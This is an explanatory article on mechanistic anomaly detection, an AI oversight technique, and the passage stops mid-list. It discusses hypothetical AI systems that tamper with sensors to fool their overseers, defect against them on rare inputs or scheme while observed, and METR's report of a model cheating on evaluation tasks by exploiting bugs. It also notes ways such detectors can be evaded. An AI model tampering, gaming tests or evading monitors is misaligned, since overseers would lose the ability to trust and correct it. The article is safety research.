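# Distinguishing anomalous mechanisms from benign distribution shift in anomaly detection

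## The problem: new situations and new reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed AI safety technique for noticing when a model's output looks good but was produced for a different reason than its past good outputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed it in 2022. They wanted to catch failures that people cannot spot by looking at results, such as a model that has learned to fool its overseers' instruments, or one that behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. This is difficult because models also meet situations nobody prepared them for, and a sensible response to a new situation may also work for a new reason. Engineers call a change in the kind of input a model receives a distribution shift. The shift is benign if the model still behaves as its overseers would want.

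### The diamond in the vault

Most of the discussion uses an example from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines a building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. The building is full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the actuators against a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. The system runs the predictor on many action sequences. People rate the forecast images, or a second model imitates their ratings, and the system carries out a sequence whose images look good. This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions themselves, so the plan can be cleverer than anything the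 owner could devise.

It is also the weakness, because the search will accept any actions that lead to good-looking images. One sequence might trap the robber, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond and make the camera keep showing it. The second is sensor tampering, which means making the sensors show a good outcome whether or not it is real. Christiano and his co-authors thought it sensible to install more cameras, including cameras that watch the other cameras, but they did not want to depend on this. A capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system is in a dangerous position anyway.

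If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture that follows a complicated act of tampering, and not by luck, its calculation must have taken the tampering into account. The missing fact is therefore present inside the model. To extract it, one could train an extra part of the model, which Christiano and colleagues called a reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training would use cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

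But two different reporters would pass that training. One translates the predictor's internal picture of the room into an answer, while the other gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. In the training cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree and score equally well. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when a reporter is needed.

### From outputs to mechanisms

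ARC therefore turned to how the forecast is produced. In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, Mark Xu, the third author of the vault report, introduced the idea with an example of ordinary anomaly detection. Nobody at a widget factory can say exactly what a bad widget is, but the average widget is good. So the staff measure several properties of every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more properties.

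This works only as well as the measurements do, and in the cases that worry Xu, the measurements fail. In his extreme example, an AI has killed everyone and hacked every heartbeat sensor and camera, so a lone survivor in a box with access to every sensor ever built could not tell that anything was wrong. No statistical test on the readings would help. Xu proposes keeping the factory's logic, which treats normal cases as the standard and departures as suspect, and applying it to the kind of reasoning that produces the system's output.

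The trusted set defines what counts as normal. It consists of examples on which the overseers assume that the model behaves well and that nobody has tampered with the sensors. In the vault example, these are situations in which the diamond appears to stay in place because it really has stayed. A large part of the approach's appeal is that the overseers can collect these examples without knowing how tampering would work. They do need to be confident that none of the examples involve tampering, and Xu presented this as an assumption that others might dispute.

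The predictor's forecasts on the trusted set follow a regular pattern that needs explaining. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) describes forecasts in which a diamond appears as a complicated arrangement of millions of pixels, looks consistent from different camera angles, and keeps its position and features over time. Random output would almost never look like this, so some part of the predictor's computation produces the pattern. That part is called a mechanism or, informally, a reason. A mechanistic anomaly is an output produced by a mechanism that does not account for the same kind of output on the trusted set.

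Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture does not change. On the trusted set, the picture stayed the same because the diamond stayed in place. Now it stays the same because someone studied the diamond's appearance and made a fake that reflects light in nearly the same way. The detector can't observe this cause directly, because it has access only to the model. The hope is that a model good enough to predict the picture of the fake has to compute it differently, and that testing whether the explanation of its past predictions still applies would detect the difference.

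### Four combinations

A detector of this kind has to track whether the input resembles the trusted set and whether the mechanism does, and the two can vary independently.

| | Familiar mechanism | Unfamiliar mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A quiet night in the vault; the diamond is on camera because nobody touched it | An ordinary input on which the model, very rarely, turns on its overseers |
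| **Unfamiliar input** | Two numbers larger than any the model has seen, added by the usual algorithm | A new kind of robbery, which the system either covers up by tampering or defeats by a new defence |

Conventional anomaly detection, applied to a model's inputs, separates the rows of this table, while mechanistic anomaly detection should separate the columns. The two mixed cells show that these are different tasks. As the Alignment Research Center post notes, a model can behave anomalously on an innocuous example and normally on an outlier.

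An AI can respond to a familiar input through an unfamiliar mechanism. Xu's example is an AI that defects against its overseers with a probability of one in a billion, or one in a trillion, on inputs that all come from the same source as the trusted set. The input on which it defects could match a million harmless ones in topic, length and style, so a detector that examines inputs would have no way to identify it. But the computation that produces the defection never determined the output on any trusted example.

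The opposite case is a model that has learned to add. Given two numbers larger than any in its training data, it adds them with the algorithm it has always used. Xu does not want this flagged, although the input is far outside the training range by any simple measure. This matters well beyond arithmetic because, strictly speaking, almost every input is new. The world can combine its parts in more ways than any dataset could cover, so a detector that flagged every new combination would be useless. In Xu's admittedly loose account, models cope through abstraction, learning forms of reasoning that carry over from one instance to the next. An AI journalist that has never reported on a coup can still report what its cameras show, as it would for any other story. If it instead began to invent its reports, or to hide the coup out of some allegiance, it would be using a new mechanism on the same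 input.

Addition is an unusually clear example, though, because people know what an algorithm for addition is and can check whether a model is still following it. There is no agreed description of the algorithm for journalism, so there is no obvious fact about whether covering a coup is "the same thing" as covering an election. Xu's answer relies on the intuition that it is.

### Where tampering and honest defence meet

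The intuition fails when the new situation demands more than a description. Filan raised this with Xu by supposing that the AI is the military command that has to respond to the coup, rather than the journalist who covers it. The AI then faces a problem it has never considered, and a good response may involve reasoning that played no part in its earlier behaviour. Xu called the general worry, that one cannot rule out the bad behaviour without ruling out much of the good, "in some sense, the heart of the issue".

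Xu's standard example is a meteor on course to kill everyone. People would want the AI to do something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it, but they would not want it to notice that everyone is distracted and start a rebellion. Both would be novel reactions to the same novel event. Filan added a case in which the AI has kept a diamond safe during training by building walls against robbers. Then the devil appears and announces that the diamond is safe only if the AI beats him at chess. An AI that plays and wins does what its owner would want, but by means with no precedent in the trusted set. Xu conceded that playing chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls.

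The same difficulty arises in the vault example. The Alignment Research Center post lists three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, only the first is familiar. A method sensitive enough to distinguish tampering from a clever defence may also distinguish a clever defence from no robbery attempt, and it would then flag the defence as anomalous just as it flags the tampering.

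A test of novelty cannot separate the plan the owner wants from the plan the owner fears, whether it looks at the input, the output or the mechanism. The input is unfamiliar in both cases, since the robbery and the planned response are unlike anything in the trusted set. The forecast image is the same in both, a diamond on its pedestal, and the mechanism is unfamiliar in both. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the hope that a training strategy could rely solely on tampering being "weird", in the sense of conceptually distinct from the normal mechanism. Tampering may well be weird, but beating the devil at chess is too, so weirdness alone cannot identify tampering.

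The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the factory the system wastes a widget, but in the vault the diamond may be stolen because the system discards the one plan that would have stopped the robber. ARC's researchers saw ways to live with some of these false alarms. A system confined to familiar mechanisms might still do things no person could do, and for some purposes it may be enough to flag everything new and have people review it. Human review would not help in the vault, where the owner wanted an AI because people could not judge the plans.

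It is still an open question whether any definition of "the same reason" counts sensor tampering as a departure from the trusted set without also counting an honest defence that nobody has seen before. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set this work aside while it studied the prior question of why models perform well at all.

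### A present-day case

Outputs that look alike but are produced differently already cause problems in measuring AI systems. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which aimed to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this figure as the time a human would need to complete tasks that the model completes half the time.

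A model can pass such a task by doing the work or by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how the cheating attempts were scored. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then had no data left. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

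METR's situation differs from the vault owner's because METR could read the model's written reasoning and compare its actions with the terms of each task. METR defines cheating by those terms, so a legitimate solution would pass even if no model had tried it before. The vault's owner has no list of forbidden actions and could not follow the plan closely enough to apply one.

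## Judging by how unusual the input or the internal activity is

The simplest way to make "the same reason" precise is to define it statistically. A detector records either the input or the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce as it processes the input) for every trusted example, and fits a probability distribution to these records. For a new example, it measures how far the record lies from the bulk of the distribution, and treats the reason as the same if the distance is below a threshold. A mechanistic anomaly is then an example with an atypical input or atypical activations.

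This definition requires no theory of what a mechanism is, works on existing networks, and uses only trusted examples, which are all the vault's owner has. Anyone using it can also draw on a large body of research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Researchers in that field distinguish between kinds of novelty, but they do not include a change of mechanism among them.

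### New appearances and new categories

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey, defines two kinds of shift using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. For an image classifier, X is the picture and Y is what it shows. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but the set of labels does not. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds the usual condition that P(Y|X), the distribution of labels for a given input, also stays the same. A covariate shift is a change in appearance, such as a move from handwritten to typed characters or from day to night. In a semantic shift, P(Y) changes and P(X) changes with it, typically because new classes appear, as when a vision system encounters a bicycle for the first time. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent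 axes.

A good model should keep answering correctly at night, because the correct answers are still available. A model with no category for bicycles has no correct answer to give when it sees one, so it should decline to answer. Detectors often confuse these two situations. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the leading detectors of the time were meant to find new categories but relied heavily on changes in appearance, so they could easily reject a familiar category in an unfamiliar style. Such a rejection is a false alarm on a benign distribution shift, in a much simpler setting than the vault.

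Even a detector that separated the two shifts perfectly would not detect changes of mechanism, because both shifts are defined by pictures and what they show, while a mechanism is part of the model's computation. In an example from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), a classifier might label a picture "airplane" because of the features of an airplane or because of a small checkerboard that an attacker has trained it to respond to. The checkerboard changes the picture far less than nightfall would, but it changes the mechanism completely. By contrast, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may be given a picture of an airplane, which is a new category, and still sort it by the features it always uses. Xu's model that defects once in a billion inputs changes its mechanism with no shift in the inputs.

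Semantic shift comes close to what the vault's owner wants to detect if Y stands for whether the diamond is really there. On the trusted set, Y is always "safe". A clever defence leaves Y at "safe", so the shift is only covariate, while a theft hidden by tampering introduces the new value "stolen". This choice of Y separates the two cases correctly, but the owner cannot determine Y from the forecast images.

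### What the detectors measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that popular detectors based on a model's internal activity are misconceived even for their original purpose of detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. One family of detectors measures how far a classifier's activations lie from those it produced in training. Another measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues think that no small change to the formulas will fix this. A classifier learns whatever separates its training classes from each other, and nothing in its training rewards it for learning what separates those classes from everything else.

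In one experiment, a small image network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached about 95% accuracy, but its activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen foreign example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Uncertainty was no better as a signal in a similar test, where a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

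The problem seems to lie partly in the activations, not just in the choice of distance. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the activations of both normal and foreign images, which no real detector could do because it would need the anomalies in advance. On the harder datasets, it still could not separate the two groups cleanly. They also tried keeping only the most useful directions in activation space. This improved a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing something about the anomalies.

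The dog result is a less serious problem for mechanistic anomaly detection than it looks. If the network calls a dog a cat because of the features it normally uses to recognise cats, the output is wrong but the mechanism is the usual one, so a detector of unusual mechanisms should not flag it. Similar activations may be decent evidence of a shared mechanism, but it is much less clear that dissimilar activations are evidence of a different one, because a distance between activations also counts differences that don't affect the output.

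### The Mahalanobis score

The standard distance shows how this happens. Let a be the vector of activations on a new example, μ the average vector on the trusted set, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies across the trusted set and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis score is

(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Kimin Lee and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance from a neural network's activations to the nearest class average at each of several layers. If the activations are uncorrelated, the squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations along each axis, each divided by the variance along that axis. A deviation therefore counts for more along an axis that hardly varied on the trusted set.

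Suppose a predictor has only two activations. One tracks where a person is standing in the vault, and its variance on the trusted set is 4 because guards and cleaners walk around. The other tracks the lighting, which is nearly constant, and its variance is 0.01. If an electrician fits a brighter bulb and the lighting activation moves by 0.5, the score is 0.5²/0.01 = 25. If a thief stands in front of the camera and holds up a photograph of the diamond, 2 units from the average position and well within the range where guards walk, the score is 2²/4 = 1.

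The harmless change scores 25 times as high as the harmful one, so no threshold flags only the harmful one. If the trusted activations follow a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that a trusted example scores above t is e^(−t/2). About 61% of trusted examples score above 1, so a threshold low enough to catch the thief would also flag most ordinary days. Only about four in a million score above 25, so almost any sensible threshold would flag the electrician.

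The example is artificial, but Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found a similar imbalance in a real network. They took a ten-class image classifier with 512 activations in its final features and ranked the directions in that space by how much the training data varied along them. A simple classifier using only the nine most variable directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, but it was only 20.5% accurate using the other 503. Those 503 were more useful than the nine for detecting foreign images (photographs of house numbers). The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of about 0.94 with the 503 alone, matching the score computed from all 512, but only 0.88 with the nine.

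So in that network the score detected anomalies mostly through activity that had little to do with the classifier's answers. This is fine for spotting strange pictures but a poor basis for defining "the same reason", because the reason for an output must have helped produce it. Still, directions that barely vary on the trusted set can matter. A mechanism that never operates on that set may leave its activations nearly constant there, so sudden movement along such a direction could mean that tampering has begun. It could equally mean that someone installed a new light bulb, and the score cannot distinguish the two.

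### Why rarity depends on the coordinates

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the trusted data follow a Gaussian distribution. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) points out that a high Mahalanobis distance corresponds exactly to a low likelihood under that distribution. (The negative logarithm of the density is half the score plus a constant.) With enough data, one could try to improve on this by learning the true density of the trusted activations and flagging any activation where that density is low.

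Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the difficulty remains even if the density model is flawless. They start from a principle that seems hard to reject: given unlimited data, a verdict of "anomalous" should not change when the data are re-described in a continuous and reversible way, since no information is lost. But probability density can change under such a re-description. If an invertible function f sends x to f(x), the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches space around x, so density falls where f spreads points out and rises where it squeezes them together.

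Suppose an activation takes values between 0 and 1, with density 1.8 on the lower half and 0.2 on the upper half. The lower half then contains 90% of the trusted examples (1.8 × 0.5), and the upper half contains 10%. If we stretch the lower half 18-fold, it runs from 0 to 9. If we also shift the upper half without stretching it, it runs from 9 to 9.5. The lower half still contains 90% of the examples, but its density is now 0.1 (1.8/18), while the upper half's density is still 0.2. A detector that flags low density would now pass the uncommon values in the upper half and flag the lower half, where most trusted examples lie.

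Stretching by 9 instead of 18 gives both halves a density of 0.2, so no value looks rarer than any other. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can give the points any densities. Requiring a standard form, for instance by transforming the activations until they follow a standard Gaussian, doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier.

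A more refined test, known as a typicality test, accepts points whose log-density is close to the average log-density. It is motivated by high-dimensional Gaussians, where the density is greatest at the centre but almost every sample lies far from it, in a thin shell. In the example stretched 18-fold, this test would still single out the upper half. After the ninefold stretch, however, every value has exactly the average log-density, so the test accepts everything. Li and colleagues add that typicality can be measured in more than one way. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian looks very atypical judged by its length as a vector, but perfectly typical judged by the average of its coordinates.

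For mechanisms the consequence is awkward. An engineer could rewrite a network so that one layer stores its values in stretched form and the next layer undoes the stretch before using them. Every output would be the same, and it would be odd to claim that the network now had different reasons for them. But the set of "rare" activations might have changed completely. (The Mahalanobis score does survive one kind of rewriting. If the engineer only rotates or rescales the activations, μ and Σ change to match and the score stays the same. It can change if the stretch is uneven, as in the example.)

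Le Lan and Dinh argue that density guarantees nothing until someone justifies the choice of coordinates, and each layer of a network offers a different set. They do not claim that density must fail. A defender of density could fairly answer that stronger claim by saying that nobody chose the network's coordinates to be misleading, since training produced them and the next layer uses them.

Overseers can avoid this dependence on coordinates by dividing the density of the trusted data by the density of the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If the anomalies in the worked example were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio would be 1.8 on the lower half and 0.2 on the upper half, however much the axis was stretched. But the overseers would have to say in advance how anomalous activations are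 distributed, and a trusted set was meant to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

### What activations add

The best argument for looking at activations is that they show some of what the model did with an input, which the input alone does not. Two inputs that look alike to any outside observer can still produce different activations.

This helps most when the new examples come from the same source as the trusted ones. When Xu's rare defector acts against its overseers, the computation behind the defection may move activations that had always been quiet. In the two-activation example, a threshold of about 41 would flag only one trusted example in a billion, and a move of 0.65 along the quiet axis would exceed it. With no benign shift, such as new light bulbs, to explain it, a deviation that large deserves suspicion. However, the trusted set must be varied enough that ordinary inputs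 don't also move the quiet activations.

The advantage shrinks when the situation is also new. Erik Jenner, who works on experimental tests of mechanistic anomaly detection, lists the shift between trusted examples and normal new ones as one factor in how difficult these problems are. That shift causes the most trouble in the vault. If the trusted set contains no robberies, any activation that tracks robbers will have stayed nearly constant across it. The activation will change when a robber arrives, whether the system then traps him or helps him hide the theft. An adversary can also craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while the internal activity looks normal, as Keenan and colleagues note, so typical activations don't prove that the behaviour is benign.

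Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, started from the hypothesis that anomalous examples produce statistically unusual network behaviour. They found that no detector was effective on every model and task. To measure the mechanism more directly, they recorded attributions as well as raw activations. Attributions estimate how far the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would move if a component's activity were replaced with, for example, its average. An activation that has no effect on the answer then contributes nothing, however unusual its value. In the two-activation example, this could remove the false alarm about the light bulb if the lighting made no difference to whether the forecast showed a diamond. It would not prevent a false alarm about an honest defence that relied on components the trusted examples had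 never used, because their contributions to the answer would be as unfamiliar as those of tampering.

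## Judging by whether an explanation of past behaviour still applies

Attributions bring a detector closer to the mechanism, but the detector still has to judge how unusual they are. In a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano proposes that overseers explain why the model's outputs on the trusted set follow a certain pattern before they look at any new example. When a new output fits the pattern, they check whether the explanation accounts for it. If it does, the reason for the output is the same as before. If not, the output is a mechanistic anomaly, and in both cases the result doesn't depend on how unusual the activations look.

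The function f runs the model on an input and returns a number representing some property of the model's output, such as whether the forecast shows the diamond. On the trusted set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the overseers want to know how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from whatever makes f vary on D, and how much comes from something new.

Suppose the vault has two cameras, and f counts how many of them show the diamond in the forecast. On 90% of trusted days the diamond is on its pedestal and both cameras show it. On the other 10% the owner is wearing it and neither camera does, so the average of f is 1.8. The explanation for this variation is that each camera shows the diamond exactly when the diamond is there. Now the predictor forecasts a new day on which both cameras show the diamond, so f is 2, a deviation of 0.2 from the average. If the predictor's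 internal picture has the diamond on its pedestal, the explanation also gives 2 and accounts for the whole deviation. If the internal picture has the diamond in a robber's bag and a photograph of it taped over each lens, the explanation gives 0, a deviation of −1.8. The difference of 2.0 between the actual and explained deviations must come from a mechanism that played no part in the trusted variation.

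The calculation is easy because the example includes a known internal variable for the diamond's presence. In a real network, someone has to find that variable or its equivalent, and define what it means for the variable to explain the forecasts.

### Explaining from the weights

An easy explanation of why the predictor keeps forecasting a diamond is that people trained it to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are. In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano calls this the teleological explanation because it cites the purpose of the training. It is true but too broad to be useful here. A predictor trained to match reality will also correctly forecast a photograph taped over the lens, so the same explanation would apply to its forecasts of tampering.

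He wants a mechanistic explanation instead, which treats the model as a fixed set of weights and derives the pattern from those weights and the properties of the inputs. This should be possible in principle, since the training history affects the model's behaviour only through the weights. Different predictors will need different explanations. A simple predictor might have built-in objects, including a diamond, and a rule that objects persist. A more complex predictor might simulate physics, so that the diamond's persistence is a remote consequence of how light reflects off atoms.

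Explanations by purpose are hard to exclude entirely. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raised the case of a vault system that hires people or builds another AI to do part of the job. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argued that it would be dangerous to explain the helpers' success by saying that they follow the goals they were given, because that explanation does not distinguish legitimate means from illegitimate ones. Christiano agreed in a 2026 comment, adding that ARC's methods could not guarantee that every system an aligned AI builds would also be aligned.

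Defining the problem by variation is meant to help with a scheming model, which behaves well while observed so that it can pursue other goals later. Christiano imagines a video predictor that secretly wants as many paperclips as possible. On the trusted set it has concluded that it needs to forecast accurately to survive, so its forecasts change only when its beliefs about the filmed scene change. Its decision to be honest is constant, so that decision doesn't explain any of the variation in its forecasts. Once it starts giving false forecasts to help a rebellion, its outputs vary with its strategy. The hope is that a detector can pick up this new source of variation, even though the same parts of the network carry out both kinds of reasoning.

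ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* illustrates how specific the explanation must be, using a model that often predicts that a camera will show a smiling human face. The explanation must distinguish cases where the model thinks a person is in front of the camera from cases where it thinks somebody will make the camera show a picture of one. In a deliberately oversimplified example, researchers find a single neuron that represents the model's belief about whether a person is there. They confirm that the neuron activates when a person should be present and that its activity leads the model to predict faces. If the model predicted a face while that neuron was inactive, the prediction would have another cause.

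People don't have to be able to read the explanation. ARC considered whether an explanation of a simple pattern in the behaviour of the language model GPT-3, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", might fit into 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3 has. No person could follow an explanation that large, but a computer might find it by searching while it trained the model. ARC conceded that explanations won't always be smaller than what they explain, and it called finding them the plan's main technical risk.

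### Heuristic arguments

A proof would be the safest kind of explanation, but for a predictor that works like a physical simulation, nobody expects to prove that a diamond in one frame will probably still be there in the next. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as unworkable in the long term. ARC therefore looked for a weaker kind of explanation that is still based on how the model works. A heuristic argument is a non-rigorous, revisable derivation that estimates a quantity by assuming things are independent unless someone has pointed out a link between them.

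*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If we know of no link between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² such pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Together, this and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method gives the same first estimate for pairs that differ by one, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The accuracy of a heuristic argument therefore depends on which links people have noticed.

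The same thing happens inside a computation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logic circuit whose output is 1 when exactly one of two gates is 1. If we treat everything in the circuit as independent, each gate has a 3/8 chance of being 1, and the output has a (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 chance of being 1, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and so agree much more often than independent gates would.

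In the vault with two cameras, each camera shows the diamond on 90% of days. If the cameras were independent, both would show it on 81% of days (0.9 × 0.9), but both show it on 90%. The gap of 0.09 is the cameras' covariance, which measures how much they vary together. We explain it by a shared cause, the diamond's presence, which is 1 on 90% of days and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If each camera simply copies the diamond's presence, their covariance equals that variance, and the estimate rises from 81% to 90%. In this approach, an explanation of a regularity is a set of such links that raises the estimate to match the model's actual behaviour.

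ARC wanted an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the estimates.
- Any proof has a counterpart among the arguments, and the estimate respects it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
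- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- Without a known link between two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Their own attempt for circuits let the user choose which correlations to track, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

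A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1, and we start with a guess of 0. Someone proves that one of the numbers is +1, so we raise the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved us further from it. Christiano and colleagues expect that a person who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed. This seems a serious problem for a safety tool, since every part of an explanation of a model's behaviour could be correct and the resulting estimate could still be misleading.

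The definition of a "mechanistic" estimate is still somewhat vague. Michael Winer's 2026 essay for the Alignment Research Center offers the rule of thumb that an estimate should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In his example, each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A pollster would check some numbers and report their average. A mechanistic estimator would presume that the scores of unchecked numbers cancel out, add up the scores it has checked, and divide by 2³⁰. If it and the pollster checked the same thousand numbers and all scored +1, the pollster would report 1 and the mechanistic estimator about one in a million. By the same standard, a thousand trusted nights without tampering do not explain why there should be none tomorrow.

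An explanation still has to take some facts for granted, but if it takes too much for granted, the method will detect nothing. In his comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano recalled that ARC had expected to accept some facts about a chess program without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. This worried him because "the model tells the truth" could then be accepted without explanation too. By 2026 ARC intended to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to assume only facts about the data, preferring the simplest. Such a method could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact, but it should not assume that a certain model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

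### A part of the network as the explanation

Alternatively, the explanation can be a part of the network. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a technique called causal scrubbing for testing claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. In its simplest form, the tester leaves those parts alone and replaces the activity of every other part with its activity on a different, randomly chosen input. If the claim is right, the network still produces the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center post mentions causal scrubbing as another way to carry out the same step of the plan, and Christiano expected it to run into similar difficulties.

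Erik Jenner's toy version of the vault predictor shows how this could work. The predictor first infers which of three states the vault is in: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone and a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it, or the diamond is gone and nothing hides the theft. It then turns that state into a camera image. Researchers who study the predictor only on trusted inputs will find the part that handles the "safe" state and its connection to the image. They will also see other parts of the network that never seem to matter on these inputs, so they will have only a partial explanation.

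We can then scrub everything outside the partial explanation, replacing its activity with activity from other trusted inputs. On a trusted night, this barely changes the forecast. When a robber puts up a screen, the diamond is in the forecast only because of the part of the network that handles screens. Scrubbing gives this part the activity it has on a trusted night, when there is no screen, so the diamond disappears from the forecast. The partial explanation no longer accounts for the output, and the detector flags that night.

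Jenner observes that the detector never used the labels "safe" and "screen". It only had to identify which parts of the network were enough to produce the forecasts on trusted inputs, not what those parts mean. This makes the task easier than interpretability research that tries to produce accounts people can understand, but it also means the detector has no information about whether a screen is bad. Suppose the predictor has another part that handles traps, and a trap stops the robber. No trusted night involved a trap, so the partial explanation leaves that part out, and scrubbing removes its contribution just as it removed the screen's. The diamond disappears from the forecast again, and the detector flags an honest defence.

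### The fake diamond and the perfect replica

The definition does better on thefts that leave no trace on camera. For the predictor that simulates physics, the explanation for a steady picture is that the camera receives light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that stays nearly the same from one frame to the next. In the Alignment Research Center post, this explanation fails for the robber's fake diamond because the arrangement of atoms has changed. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails because the light from those atoms no longer determines what the camera records.

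A much better robber might leave a replica that matches the diamond down to the position of every atom. An explanation based only on the atoms keeping the same arrangement would still apply, so the detector would not flag the theft. Christiano responds by asking why the arrangement normally stays the same. The atoms of a diamond sit in a deep potential well, so they settle back into place after a small disturbance. The robber's swap is an enormous disturbance, and it leaves the arrangement unchanged only because somebody carefully planned it that way, not because the well is deep.

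Christiano suspects that a robber may be fundamentally unable to steal the diamond while keeping it on camera for the normal reason. If a robber did manage it, he thinks we could plausibly define the act as not stealing. He cares less about the definition than about realistic cases in which people appear to be safe. His argument is persuasive for the replica, but it depends on how far back the explanation goes. We would detect the theft if the explanation went back to the forces holding the atoms in place, but not if it went back only as far as their positions.

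Extending the explanation further back also makes the detector more likely to flag honest actions. Suppose a conservator lifts the diamond between two frames, cleans the pedestal, and puts the diamond back in the same position. On the trusted set, the diamond stayed in place because nothing moved it, but here it is in place because the conservator planned to put it back. An explanation that goes back far enough to catch the replica may well fail to apply here too, for much the same reason.

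### Leaving mechanisms out

So far we have assumed that the explanation describes a single mechanism, but a real network probably has many separate mechanisms that produce the same regularity. The explanation may also include the tampering that the overseers fear. Even if no trusted example involves tampering, a good predictor may give it a small probability on similar inputs, and a complete explanation of the predictions would then include it. A detector that checked only whether the explanation covers a new output would let tampering pass.

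The Alignment Research Center post proposes a way to deal with this when the overseers don't know which mechanisms are bad. It uses sub-explanations, which are explanations from which some mechanisms have been left out. The rule works like this:

1. The overseers find an explanation of the regularity on the trusted set and list its mechanisms.
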